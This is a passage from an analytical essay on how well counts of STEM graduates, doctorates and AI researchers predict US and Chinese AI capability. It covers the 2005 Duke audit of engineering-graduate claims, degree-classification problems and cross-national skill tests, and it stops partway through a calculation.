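# How Well Talent and Graduate Counts Predict National AI Capability

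## Talent counts and what they are used to predict

Talent counts are statistics on how many scientists, engineers or AI researchers a country trains or employs. Analysts, officials and journalists often use them to forecast which country will lead in artificial intelligence. The most familiar one compares how many people in each country complete a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) in a given year. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University counted about 3.57 million STEM graduates in China in 2020 and about 820,000 in the United States, a ratio of roughly 4.4 to one. These totals include everything from two-year associate degrees to doctorates.

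CSET used the comparison to make a forecast, writing that countries with more STEM graduates are "better poised to make technological breakthroughs" in fields such as AI. Its analysts warned that the raw number leaves out other differences between countries, so they also gave each country's STEM share of all graduates (over 40 percent in China, 20 percent in the United States). World Population Review, a statistics website, repeated the 3.57 million figure in its newsletter without the warning and called China's leadership in AI "no surprise".

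Other writers make the same argument with different numbers. *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, compares China's nearly 2 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 with just under 900,000 in the United States, and warns that the United States could cede ground in AI, semiconductors and weapons. The Council on Competitiveness' *US vs. China Investments in Higher Education and Scientific Research* (2025) gives a China-to-US ratio of five to one for engineers and computer scientists. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives eight to one for engineers and scientists. Brown (2025), in *Chinese education and the plan for technology dominance*, gives ten to one and describes China's 5 million yearly STEM graduates as "the single most important asset"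 the country has. These writers count different degrees, fields and years, so their ratios range from about two to one to ten to one.

The press and lobby groups shorten the claim further. CNA puts the forecast in a headline, *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026). FOX 13 Seattle's *Report warns US education system lagging in global AI race* covers a Bipartisan Policy Center warning that American universities produce too few science and engineering graduates to stay competitive. Press and lobby accounts sometimes mislabel the numbers too. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) projected that by 2025 China would produce more than 77,000 STEM PhDs a year, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Business Roundtable's *The State of Immigration* gives the same two numbers as totals for STEM "graduates", which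 understates China's graduates more than fortyfold.

### Why graduates might be an early signal

There is a sensible argument for using talent counts to predict AI capability. People do the research, and AI companies pay heavily for them. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) puts labour at 29 to 49 percent of total costs at labs that train frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. In the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026), Amy Zegart and Emerson Victoria Johnston argue that people are harder to develop, stockpile or replace than the chips and data centres by which analysts usually measure the US–China competition.

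Training is also slow. Isler (2026), the chief science officer of the Federation of American Scientists, told a House subcommittee that the median US doctorate in science and engineering in 2023 came 8.0 years after the bachelor's degree. A country that wants more researchers in 2034 therefore needs the students now or has to recruit researchers trained abroad. Graduate counts could help forecast AI capability years ahead, much as birth counts help forecast demand for school places.

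Critics of Chinese universities point to rote learning and unemployed graduates. Brookings' 2026 commentary *Why China is winning in tech* accepts that quantity is not quality but argues that a small top share of a huge pool is still a lot of people. If one STEM graduate in a thousand in each country were good enough to do frontier work, China's class of 2020 would contain 3,570 such people and the American class 820.

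How much that gap matters depends on how many such people a country can use. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou start-up whose January 2025 model rivalled American systems, had about 200 people by Brown's account. If a few hundred very good researchers are enough for a frontier lab, both countries produce enough every year and the surplus matters little. Advocates of the graduate comparison mostly assume that each extra researcher adds something, which would make the surplus important.

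### Four counts that share a name

Writers use the word "talent" for at least four quantities. The number of people who graduate each year is a flow, while the size of a country's technical workforce at one moment is a stock. Elite researchers are a small part of that workforce, and the teams that build frontier models are smaller still.

Next year's talent stock is this year's stock, plus the graduates who take up technical work and the people who arrive from abroad or from other occupations, minus those who emigrate, retire or change careers. The Council of Economic Advisers names three such channels for AI (education, migration, and switching between sectors) and treats the last two as no less important than education, the only one a graduate count covers.

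Stocks also move slowly. The US STEM workforce had 37 million people in 2024, according to NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science and engineering. If all 820,000 graduates of 2020 had joined it, they would have added about 2 percent. But the size of the stock depends on who is counted. The National Science Foundation's *U.S. Science, Technology, Engineering, Mathematics Talent* includes registered nurses, pharmacy technicians, electricians and farmers, which makes about a quarter of all American workers STEM workers. The OECD (2026) includes only science, engineering and computing professionals, who make up about 7 percent of employment in its member countries and the EU. It also counts workers by function, and all researchers, technicians and support staff in research and development make up almost 1.6 percent of employment in the average member country. The share of researchers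 within that group also varies, from 68 percent on average to 42 percent in China.

The main trackers of elite researchers count authors of papers at leading AI conferences. In *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang call the competition over AI models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". In their sample of authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 41 percent work in China and 34 percent in the United States.

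China's lead over the United States is smaller in narrower counts of talent. The ratio is 4.4 to one for all STEM graduates, about 1.2 to one for science and engineering doctorates (53,000 in China in 2022 and 45,000 in the United States in 2023, according to NCSES), and about 1.2 to one for elite AI researchers. Forecasts based on total graduates and on conference authors would both put China ahead, but by very different margins.

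### Three meanings of AI capability

The outcome being predicted is defined just as loosely. "Leading in AI" can mean building the best frontier models, producing the most research or the most influential research, or spreading AI through the economy so that hospitals, factories and offices get real use from it. A country can do well at one of these and poorly at another. The Council of Economic Advisers found in January 2025 that China awarded more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States, but that the United States still led the world in producing frontier models. Different measures of research can also rank countries differently. According to NCSES, China published 31 percent of the world's science and engineering articles in 2024 and the United States 12 percent, but American authors had the higher share of highly cited work in several fields, including computer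 science.

Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that leadership means both having leading AI companies and applying AI in every sector of the economy. He said that designing advanced chips requires brilliant engineers, training models requires more engineers, and deploying AI at scale requires the most. If he is right, a count in the millions is most relevant to deployment and least relevant to the frontier.

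The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2023) centres his work on this distinction. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, he said that a government that wants to be first with an invention will deepen its pool of top experts, while one that wants the invention to raise growth will widen its base of ordinary engineers and connect universities to firms. In Senate testimony, Ding warned that assessments based on innovation are misleading about long-run growth when a country's ability to invent differs from its ability to spread inventions. He said this applied to economic competition, and less to other ways AI might affect national security.

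By this reasoning, counts of elite talent should correlate with frontier models, and broad counts of engineers should correlate with diffusion. China fits the second pairing poorly. It has the most STEM graduates in the world, yet according to ChinaTalk's summary of Ding's research, it does much worse at diffusion than most accounts imply. A large number of engineers may be necessary for diffusion but far from sufficient.

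### What would count as a prediction

The Star's *Brainpower or state control?* (2025), reprinted from *The New York Times*, reports that many people in China took DeepSeek's success as proof that the country's education system equals or surpasses the American one. It also notes that China had long produced vast numbers of STEM graduates without a reputation for innovation. The count was large both in the years without breakthroughs and in the year with one, so it could not by itself have predicted the breakthrough.

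To predict AI capability, a talent count must at least rank countries in the right order. Comparing only China and the United States is a very weak test of this, because a random guess would name the leader correctly half the time. With more countries, the graduate count soon gives wrong rankings. India has about 2.55 million STEM graduates a year, according to World Population Review, three times the American number, yet nobody ranks India above the United States in frontier models. CSET found that Brazil and Mexico had overtaken Japan in graduate numbers by 2020, and suggested that this might position them for future success.

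The forecaster also has to state the time lag in advance, because almost any forecast can be made to look right if the lag is chosen afterwards. The lag depends on the kind of capability being forecast. Someone who took a bachelor's degree in 2020 and went on at the median American pace would finish a doctorate in 2028, while someone who went straight to a software job could have been helping a company adopt AI within a year or two.

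Finally, the count has to add information to what population, money and compute (the computing power for training and running models) already give. In the form of an equation, for country *i* at time *t* and a lag of *L* years:

capability(*i*, *t* + *L*) = *a* + *b*₁ · population(*i*, *t*) + *b*₂ · money(*i*, *t*) + *b*₃ · compute(*i*, *t*) + *c* · talent(*i*, *t*) + error

If *c* is close to zero, the talent count adds almost nothing to a forecast based on the other inputs. A stricter test is whether the equation forecasts countries and years outside the original data better with the talent term than without it. Investors and data centres may follow researchers, so money and compute may already contain the effect of talent. For this reason, every input is measured at *t*, the date of the forecast. A talent count that predicts money or compute arriving after *t* would still improve the forecast.

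China's 4.4-to-one lead in STEM graduates in 2020 adds little to what population alone would have predicted. ITIF itself attributes part of the gap to China having four times the population, and dividing by four leaves a per-head ratio of about 1.1 to one. By contrast, the United States led in private AI investment in 2025, with $285.9 billion to China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford figures in Fortune (2026).

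### The chain from graduate to capability

Between a degree and a country's AI capability there are several steps, and at each of them some graduates drop out. For the graduates of one year the arithmetic is:

AI workers = graduates × share in a relevant field × share with sufficient skill × share who stay in the country × share who work in AI

Each share is a fraction of the people left after the previous step. A comparison of graduate totals holds for AI workers only if the product of the four shares is about the same in both countries. Modest differences can invalidate the comparison. If each American share were about 44 percent higher than the Chinese one, the four advantages would multiply to 4.4 and cancel China's lead in graduates.

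The share of graduates in relevant fields is the easiest share to estimate for the United States. The Council of Economic Advisers judged 154 of 2,320 fields of study relevant to AI software or hardware. Only 205 students, American and foreign, earned a US doctorate labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, and 1,484 earned one in computer science. The Council could not do the same for China, which publishes its degree counts under headings as broad as "science".

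Skill is harder to judge from a degree. China's labour ministry reported a shortage of more than five million AI professionals in 2020, with one qualified person for every ten AI jobs, according to Asia News Network's *China faces talent shortage amid DeepSeek-fuelled AI jobs surge*. That was the same year China had 3.57 million STEM graduates. The ministry would have reason to exaggerate the shortage if it wanted more training places, but China evidently had too few people who could do AI work despite its many STEM graduates.

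Graduate counts also don't track where people work after they graduate. About three-quarters of temporary visa holders who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States are still there after five years, and about two-thirds after ten, according to NCSES figures. The rest are included in the American graduate count but work elsewhere. Similarly, a researcher with a Chinese degree and a job in California is counted as a Chinese graduate, not an American one. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* attributes the American edge to the ability to attract, keep and use people from elsewhere, and treats the contest as one between systems.

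Many graduates who stay never work in AI. A graduate with a machine learning background may go into finance, an example the Council of Economic Advisers gives, and could return to AI if pay or policy changed. Other people work in AI without appearing in degree statistics. OpenAI, for example, has hired researchers straight out of high school. In China, the official urban youth unemployment rate passed 20 percent in 2023, and Brookings cites analysts who see a mismatch between graduates' skills and employers' needs.

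The people who remain also need compute, a separate input. Miller cites median estimates that China's capacity to make the most advanced classes of chip in 2026 and 2027 will be under 5 percent of the West's. Chinese firms have partly worked around the shortage by renting data centres abroad. Researchers without enough chips can still write papers, find ways to train models with less compute or help factories use existing models. A compute shortage therefore probably weakens the link between talent and frontier models more than the links between talent and research or diffusion.

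## How graduate statistics are put together

Anyone counting graduates has to decide which subjects to include and whether a two-year technician's diploma counts the same as a doctorate. Governments make these choices differently, so part of the gap between two national totals can come from those choices alone. The best-documented case is a comparison of engineering graduates that circulated in Washington in 2005, because a team at Duke University examined the records behind it.

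### The Duke audit

Fortune magazine reported in July 2005 that China had graduated 600,000 engineers in 2004, India 350,000 and the United States 70,000. That October the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, repeated the numbers in *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a report on American competitiveness. Deborah Stine, who led the study, told a Wall Street Journal columnist that the committee had assumed Fortune checked its numbers. According to Bracey, in *Don't believe stats on foreign engineers*, the Chinese number most likely came from a 2002 speech by Ray Bingham, then head of a semiconductor company. The Journal columnist could find no obvious source for the Indian number.

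The Academies' backing helped the comparison spread, and the US secretaries of education and commerce both used it. In February 2006, after the Duke team had published its results, the Academies revised their figures to about 350,000 Chinese and 140,000 American graduates with four-year degrees in engineering, computer science and information technology. Senior officials told Inside Higher Ed, a higher education news site, that the original report had already contributed to President Bush's decision to launch a large science education programme. The commerce secretary was still repeating the old numbers to manufacturers in March.

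*Where the Engineers Are* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2007) describes how the Duke researchers Ben Rissing, Gary Gereffi, Ryan Ong and Vivek Wadhwa checked the claim. They doubted it because American salary and employment data showed no shortage of engineers, while executives who did business in India and China told them of shortages there. American degree data were easy to get, but for the other figures they had to contact more than 200 Chinese and 100 Indian universities. The Chinese universities sent totals without any detail, and some Indian ones said they did not know how many engineering colleges were affiliated with them.

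The researchers turned to China's Ministry of Education and to NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association. The ministry published its detailed tables on advanced degrees only in yearbooks that generally may not leave China. The researchers and some local students searched government libraries and bookshops in Beijing until they had ten years of data.

The Duke team found that the three national totals covered different things. China's education ministry added up reports from provinces that had no common definition of an engineer, so a motor mechanic could count as one. Any bachelor's degree with "engineering" in its title seemed to qualify, whatever its subject or standard. Nearly half of the Chinese degrees were two- or three-year short-cycle degrees. The American total, by contrast, was too narrow. *Engineers Aim for a Quality Boost* (Normile and Xin, 2008) reports that it left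 out computer science and information technology, which the Duke team thought belonged in a broad definition of engineering.

The team first published its own count in December 2005, in Duke University's *Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate*. The table below combines the numbers that Bracey and Epstein, in *Quality vs. Quantity in Engineering*, took from that report. The last three columns cover engineering, computer science and information technology.

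| Country | Original claim | Degrees at all levels | Short-cycle degrees | Four-year degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 600,000 | 644,106 | over 290,000 | 351,537 |
| India | 350,000 | 215,000 | 103,000 | 112,000 |
| United States | 70,000 | 222,335 | 84,898 | 137,437 |

The original claim's figure of 600,000 for China was slightly below a real official total, but it was compared with an American number that used a narrower definition. When the definitions match, China leads the United States by 2.6 to one on four-year degrees and 2.9 to one on all degrees, rather than 8.6 to one. India's position changes much more, from five times the American number to about four-fifths of it on four-year degrees. A forecaster who ranked the three countries by the original numbers would therefore have wrongly placed India ahead of the United States.

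The Duke audit's corrected ratio of about two and a half Chinese engineering graduates to each American one soon became too low. It also mixed two academic years. In the team's own 2007 table, the Chinese figure of 351,537 is the ministry's count for 2002–03, while the American figure of 137,437 is for 2003–04. The ministry counted 442,463 graduates in 2003–04, which makes the ratio 3.2 to one. The ratio rose to 3.9 to one in 2004–05 (517,225 against 133,854), and the official Chinese count reached about 575,000 in 2005–06. The researchers warned that the ministry's series might be a substantial overestimate. They thought figures from a Chinese education network were more accurate, but these covered only two years (282,610 and 361,270 graduates). Both series were rising fast.

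The growth resulted from a policy the Chinese government began in 1999 to turn elite science and engineering education into mass education and to lower engineers' salaries. Engineering enrolment rose by more than 140 percent in five years, while the number of technical schools fell from 4,098 to 2,884 and their staff shrank by 24 percent. Universities took in the extra students by making classes much larger, so a 2005 graduate may not have had the same training as a 1999 graduate, though both count equally in the statistics.

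### The international classification of degrees

The International Standard Classification of Education (ISCED), which UNESCO maintains, prevents the crudest of these mismatches by giving every qualification a level and a field. Level 5 covers short-cycle degrees, level 6 bachelor's degrees, level 7 master's degrees and level 8 doctorates, so a compiler who follows ISCED would not put a Chinese two-year diploma next to an American bachelor's degree. A separate list, last revised in 2013, sorts subjects into fields.

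Translating each country's own categories into the standard still takes a lot of judgement. NCSES's *Methodology Notes for International Degree Data* acknowledge that this unavoidably leads to some overcounting or undercounting. China files political science and sociology under law and publishes no separate numbers for them, so NCSES has to count either all Chinese law graduates as social scientists or none of them. It chose none. Some countries also have long first degrees, which take at least five years and end at master's level. The United States reports no such degrees, so its first degrees are all bachelor's degrees, while a first degree in other countries may involve a year or more of extra study.

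Sources also change. NCSES took its Chinese numbers from the national statistical yearbook up to 2015 and from Ministry of Education tables after that. For India, it used OECD data until the OECD stopped publishing them, then switched to a government survey. Its Indian totals also differ from those in its previous edition because it revised its list of fields. Part of a trend in such a series can therefore come from a change of source.

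### What the 3.57 million contains

CSET's 2020 comparison, the source of the 3.57 million Chinese and 820,000 American graduates, followed the international standard. It counted graduates in information and communication technology, engineering, construction, manufacturing, natural sciences, mathematics and statistics, but not medicine or agriculture. It used the same degree levels for every country, so the mistake of 2005 does not affect its 4.4-to-one ratio.

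CSET's total for China counts a two-year diploma in construction and a doctorate in machine learning as one graduate each, and CSET gave no breakdown by level. Other counts allow a rough estimate. ITIF's *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) reports nearly 2 million Chinese bachelor's degrees in science and engineering for 2020, which leaves about 1.6 million of CSET's total at other levels. Some of those are advanced degrees. Chinese universities awarded about 261,500 master's degrees in engineering and 82,000 doctorates in all subjects in 2022, according to Ministry of Education data in Statista's *Number of graduates from master's and doctor's degree programs at public universities* (2023). Subtracting these leaves about 1.2 million, a third of the total, and most of these must be short-cycle degrees.

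The true share is probably higher. For the same year, ITIF counted just under 900,000 American bachelor's degrees, more than CSET counted at all levels combined. This is possible only if ITIF's "science and engineering" covers more subjects than CSET's "STEM". The Chinese 2 million would then also include bachelor's degrees that CSET left out, and short-cycle graduates would have to make up the difference.

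Short-cycle graduates can install and maintain equipment, and some will go on to take a bachelor's degree. They matter for spreading AI through factories and offices, but much less for training frontier models. The American total also includes associate degrees, so removing short-cycle degrees would shrink both totals.

Newer counts show a wider gap in some fields. The Council on Competitiveness put China's yearly output of engineers and computer scientists at about 1.25 million in 2025, against 250,000 in the United States, and found that Chinese bachelor's degrees in these fields had increased tenfold in two decades. The Duke team counted roughly the same subjects for 2004 and found a ratio of under three to one. The Council of Economic Advisers found almost six Chinese bachelor's degrees in science and engineering for every American one in 2022. ITIF's ratio for 2020 was about 2.2 to one,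 for what sounds like the same category. Two years of growth cannot explain the difference, so most of it must come from which subjects each count included.

### Graduates per head

China had about 1,411 million people in 2020 and the United States about 331 million. CSET's totals then give these rates:

- China: 3,570,000 ÷ 1,411 = about 2,530 graduates per million people
- United States: 820,000 ÷ 331 = about 2,480 graduates per million people

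China and the United States are within 2 percent of each other in graduates per head under CSET's definition, but other reasonable counts from the same few years give different results. ITIF's count of bachelor's degrees gives China about 1,400 graduates per million people and the United States about 2,700. The Council of Economic Advisers' ratio for 2022, adjusted for China's population being 4.2 times as large, gives China about 1.4 times as many graduates per head as the United States.

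Whether forecasters should use the total number of graduates or the number per million people has been in dispute since the Duke audit. The team reported that in 2004 the United States awarded 758 engineering and computing degrees per million people, China 497 and India 199, and took this as a sign of American strength. Wadhwa dismissed comparisons of totals, telling Epstein that China also has more dentists than the United States, and that China and India need more engineers than the United States just to deal with their own infrastructure.

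Wadhwa's argument has some merit. Suppose that in 2004 every country needed 200 new four-year engineers per million people to keep its roads, power stations and offices running. China would have had about 92,000 left for other work and the United States about 79,000, so China's lead would have shrunk from 2.6:1 to 1.2:1. But it would have shrunk only because China trained fewer engineers per head. When two countries train the same number per head, as in CSET's count for 2020, subtracting the same need per head leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Wadhwa's argument would then work only if China needed more engineers per head than the United States. That is plausible for a poorer country with more left to build, but less so as China gets richer.

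The Council of Economic Advisers granted that graduates per head may reflect how good a country's universities are, but thought total graduates more relevant to international competition and leadership in AI. The reasoning is that research has to be done only once. A better training method is as useful to a country of a billion people as to one of ten million, and the country with more people looking for it has more chances to find it. The Council's data partly support this choice. Britain and Australia produce more science and engineering graduates per head than the United States, China or India, but neither is ahead of the United States or China in frontier models.

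For spreading AI, the rate seems a better guide than the total. Each hospital or factory that adopts AI needs its own people to install and adapt it, and a country with four times as many factories needs about four times as many of these people. So a total much larger than the American one may be just enough.

In *An Academic Perspective on the Globalization of Engineering*, Charles Vest, who became president of the National Academy of Engineering, acknowledged the National Academies' error. He agreed with Wadhwa that a country with less than 5 percent of the world's people should not expect to train as many engineers as China or India. But he thought the trend should still worry Americans, because they would have to compete in a world economy that depends more and more on technical knowledge. A forecaster might likewise treat a rising total as informative even where the level is hard to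 interpret.

### Doctorates

The Duke researchers, who had found that the undergraduate gap was smaller than claimed, wrote that China was "racing ahead" of the United States and India in engineering and technology PhDs. They considered the ministry's data suspect and excluded 2001–02 as an outlier, but thought the trend was real.

Even doctorates, which look easier to compare than bachelor's degrees because there are fewer of them and most involve research, are classified differently in the United States and China. Zwetsloot and colleagues had to match seven American fields, one of which is computer science, with four much broader Chinese ones (science, engineering, agriculture and medicine). Medicine was the hardest to place because it includes clinical training and traditional Chinese medicine as well as research subjects such as epidemiology and pharmacology, and China's education ministry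 publishes no finer breakdown. It made up about a fifth of the Chinese doctorates they counted for 2019, while medical sciences made up under a tenth of the American ones.

They kept medicine in their main count and also worked out the numbers under other definitions:

| Fields counted | US 2019 | China 2019 | US 2025 (projected) | China 2025 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM with health sciences | 33,759 | 49,498 | 39,959 | 77,179 |
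| STEM without health sciences | 30,609 | 39,830 | 35,622 | 59,053 |
| Science and engineering with social sciences | 43,398 | 41,890 | 49,538 | 61,326 |

The headline projection of 77,000 against 40,000, almost two to one, comes from the top row. The ratio is 1.7 to one without the health sciences and 1.2 to one with the social sciences. In 2019 the United States was still slightly ahead on the last definition, and clearly ahead in doctorates across all subjects (73,052 to 62,578). The middle row is the most relevant to AI, because few doctors or sociologists build AI models, but most of the people it counts are in other branches of science and engineering.

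The number of American graduates depends heavily on whether foreign students are included. They earned about 42 percent of American STEM doctorates between 2010 and 2019, while in China they made up about 7 percent of doctoral students in 2018. Zwetsloot and colleagues also gave a count without foreign students, which widens China's projected lead for 2025 to more than three to one. Leaving them out makes sense if a forecaster expects them to go home, but a large majority have stayed. The choice matters more in AI than elsewhere because non-citizens earned 59 percent of AI-relevant doctorates in the United States in 2022, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

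China had awarded about 93 STEM doctorates for every 100 students who entered a programme six years earlier. Based on the 83,134 entrants in 2019, Zwetsloot and colleagues projected about 77,000 doctorates in 2025. The United States publishes no matching count of entrants, so they assumed that American doctorates would grow by 2.85 percent a year, the rate at which new enrolments had been growing. Six years of growth at that rate from 33,759 in 2019 gives the 39,959 in the table.

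In 2022, three years into the projection and halfway through it, China produced more doctorates than Zwetsloot and colleagues had projected. ITIF counts 50,970 Chinese doctorates for that year, 18 percent above the projected 43,140, in a series whose earlier values match the row without health sciences. The American projection of 33,020 was close to ITIF's 33,820. The gap for China is similar under the definition that includes social sciences. NCSES counts 53,000 Chinese doctorates in 2022, 17 percent more than projected, while the American total of 45,000 in 2023 is 5 percent less than projected. Under that definition, the projection had the United States ahead until 2023, but China overtook it sooner.

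Zwetsloot and colleagues had anticipated one way this could happen. They used a six-year lag, but noted that most Chinese doctoral students reportedly finish in three to five years. The 2022 result falls between their projections for 2023 and 2024, as if the large intakes of the late 2010s had graduated more than a year early. If so, the projection was roughly right about how many students would finish but wrong about when, and its figure of 77,000 for 2025 was probably too low. Statista's figure of 82,000 doctorates in all subjects in 2022 also suggests that the projections were too low. If four-fifths of those were in STEM, as in 2019, China awarded about 65,000 STEM doctorates that year, nearly 10,000 more than projected.

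*China's Graduate Student Enrollment Surged 62% in Past Six Years* (Zhang, 2024) reports that about 153,300 people started doctorates in China in 2023, 83 percent more than in 2017. If the STEM share and completion rate stay the same, that intake would produce about 114,000 STEM doctorates by 2029. But more students may drop out when universities expand this fast, a risk that Zwetsloot and colleagues raised about the earlier, smaller expansion.

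Estimates of China's lead over the United States in science and engineering doctorates vary by source, even for past years. A forecast that uses a doctorate ratio therefore depends on which source it draws on. The Council of Economic Advisers found that China awarded 99 percent more of these doctorates than the United States in 2022, up from 65 percent more in 2018. ITIF's figures put the 2022 lead at 51 percent, and NCSES's put it at about 18 percent, though NCSES's American total is from a year later. The Council gave a range of 1.5 to two times the American number for its own comparison, because the American count differs between US and OECD data.

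### Counting the degrees that matter for AI

All the counts so far include people whose training has little to do with AI. The Council of Economic Advisers tried to exclude them by listing 154 of 2,320 fields as relevant to AI, with advice from industry experts. It sorted these fields by whether they are relevant to software or hardware, and whether directly or indirectly. For example, it classed computer science as directly relevant to software, electrical engineering as directly relevant to hardware, and materials engineering as indirectly relevant to hardware. It classed astronautical engineering as not relevant.

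The list is broad and includes computer game programming, welding engineering technology and solar energy technology. Some of these belong to the supply chain for chips and data centres, but welders and machine learning researchers are very different kinds of AI talent. The Council wanted to measure the pool that AI firms and their suppliers could hire from, so it also counted people who work in other industries.

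A detailed classification of fields can reveal changes that a STEM total would hide. American bachelor's degrees in AI-relevant fields more than doubled between 2010 and 2022, and computer and information science accounted for 42 percent of the increase. Degrees closer to research grew more slowly, with master's degrees up 71 percent and doctorates up 48 percent.

Because China's graduate statistics use broad headings, the Council could not do the same there, so it compared the two countries on science and engineering as a whole. To test how good a substitute this was, it grouped the detailed American fields into the broad categories it thought a country like China would use. About a third of the graduates in these categories were in fields with no relevance to AI, such as palaeontology or forest engineering. Fewer than 5 percent of AI-relevant graduates fell outside them. The Council considered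 this good enough for international comparisons.

That test shows how well the broad category works for the United States. It works equally well for China only if Chinese students choose a similar mix of subjects, and the published data don't show whether they do. China is building railways and cities quickly, so it may well train a larger share of civil engineers.

About two-thirds of American science and engineering graduates are in AI-relevant fields. On the Council's ratio for 2022, China would match the United States in AI-relevant doctorates if only about a third of its science and engineering doctorates were in those fields. For bachelor's degrees, with a ratio of nearly six to one, about one in nine would be enough. The Chinese and American shares are unlikely to differ that much, so China very probably leads on the Council's broad definition at both levels, though by an unknown margin.

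A narrower definition does not guarantee that countries can be compared. American universities awarded 1,987 doctorates in computer science in 2019. China's education ministry includes computer science doctorates in its totals for engineering (23,384) and science (13,562) and does not list them separately.

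## What tests of students' skills show

Counting degrees gives every graduate equal weight, regardless of skill. A country that trains four times as many computer scientists as another could still have fewer good ones. Giving students in both countries the same exam is the direct way to find out. Prashant Loyalka, an education researcher at Stanford University, led an international team that did this in China, India, Russia and the United States. The team's 2019 paper compares what computer science students know at the end of their degrees, and its 2021 paper tracks what computing and engineering students learn during their degrees.

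### A computer science exam in four countries

The team behind the 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* used a two-hour exam from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit organisation. The exam has 66 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as algorithms, systems and software engineering, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. College Seniors Beat Peers from China, India, Russia on CS Exam* (2019). The questions use pseudocode, an informal notation for programs, so knowing a particular programming language gives no advantage.

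The World Bank's *Who Trains the Best Computer Scientists?* describes how the students were sampled. The researchers first looked for Chinese, Indian and Russian degrees with course requirements similar to American ones. They then drew representative samples of elite and ordinary universities, picked departments and classes at random within them, and tested every final-year student in those classes. This gave them 678 students in China, 364 in India and 551 in Russia. For the United States, they used scores ETS already held for 6,847 final-year students.

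The Americans scored 0.76 to 0.88 standard deviations higher on average than the students in the other three countries, so the average American scored higher than about 80 percent of them. The differences between China, India and Russia were too small to distinguish from chance. Students at elite American universities outscored students at elite universities in the other three countries by about 0.85 standard deviations. The average American scored about the same as the elite students in those countries.

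Foreign students at American universities do not explain the U.S. lead. Stanford News' *Computer science college seniors in U.S. outperform peers* reports that the lead held among students who named English alone as their best language, who made up 89 percent of the American sample.

In *U.S. Students Have Achieved World Domination in Computer Science Skills*, Perry considers the scores alongside the number of graduates. American universities produced about 65,000 computer science graduates a year, and the other three countries produced 417,000 combined. But China's elite programmes produced only about half as many graduates as American elite programmes, and India's about an eighth. On these figures, the United States had far fewer graduates than China in total, but its elite graduates were more numerous and higher-scoring.

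The evidence is stronger for the three foreign countries, where the team chose the students, than for the United States, where it relied on universities that already used the ETS exam and may differ from the rest. The exam is also American and broad, while Chinese and Russian universities divide computing into more specialised degrees. The team matched degrees by their core courses to reduce this mismatch, but the exam may still favour students with broad training.

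### What students learn during the degree

American students probably began university behind in mathematics and science, so their lead at the end surprised Loyalka, he told Times Higher Education (*In computer science, US graduates have global edge*). *Skill Levels and Gains in University STEM Education*, a 2021 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, helps to explain how Chinese students could lose a head start.

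Researchers tested more than 30,000 computer science and electrical engineering students in China, India and Russia. *The Quality of Engineering Education in Russia and Elsewhere*, a set of slides by Loyalka, Kardanova and Chirikov (2016), describes the project's design. The team tested first-year and third-year students in autumn 2015 and planned to test the same students again in their second and fourth years. The tests covered mathematics and physics in the first half of the degree and critical thinking throughout, including skills such as judging evidence, building a valid argument and telling causes from explanations. ETS supplied American scores for critical thinking only.

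Chinese and American students started university with similar critical thinking scores, well above those of Indian and Russian students, according to *STEM Student Learning across Countries* (Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov, 2021). Chinese first-years also had the highest scores in mathematics and physics. Over the next two years, Indian and Russian students improved in mathematics, while Chinese students' scores stagnated or declined. In the last two years of university, critical thinking scores fell in China, India and Russia. American students made large gains in those years, according to *University Education in China*, a brief from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI).

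The losses in China occurred at non-elite universities. The blog post *大学STEM教育的技能水平和收获* (zhangrelay, 2023) reproduces the paper's results by type of university. Students at non-elite Chinese universities lost 0.51 standard deviations in critical thinking over their last two years and 0.33 in mathematics over their first two. Students at elite Chinese universities neither gained nor lost in their first two years. In every year of the degree, they scored 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations higher in critical thinking than students at elite universities in India and Russia.

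Loyalka blames incentives. In Times Higher Education's *Many science courses ‘fail to improve critical thinking’* (2021), he said that Chinese students are "virtually guaranteed" to graduate on time and that employers judge them by the university they attended. A student therefore gains more by getting into a good university than by working hard there. The survey in *Quality of effort in college activities and learning gains* fits this explanation. Chinese undergraduates reported less effort on coursework, less contact with teachers and smaller gains in intellectual skills than American norms. They also reported larger gains in science and technology, which fits less well. All of these results are students' own estimates.

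Differences in who goes to university complicate the comparison with Russia. The Chinese students in the project came from about the top 8 percent of their age group and the Russians from the top 40 percent. In preliminary results, Loyalka and colleagues compared the Chinese students with only the top fifth of the Russians. The Chinese lead in first-year mathematics shrank from 1.4 standard deviations to 0.66, and among third-years the Russians were 0.31 ahead. If the team picked that top fifth by their scores on the same test, luck would inflate the Russians' results, but it would do so in both years.

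The two papers therefore rank countries differently depending on the skill. Chinese students scored about the same as Indian and Russian students in computer science and higher in critical thinking. Neither paper compares Chinese and American students in mathematics or physics. Since AI research draws heavily on mathematics, the computer science exam may overstate the American advantage in relevant skills.

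### Counting graduates above a bar

A simple calculation shows how far a skill gap could offset China's larger number of graduates. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that they spread equally widely in both countries, and that the Chinese average is 0.8 standard deviations below the American one. The number of a country's graduates above a bar is then:

graduates above the bar = *N* × [1 − Φ((*bar* − *mean*) / *SD*)]

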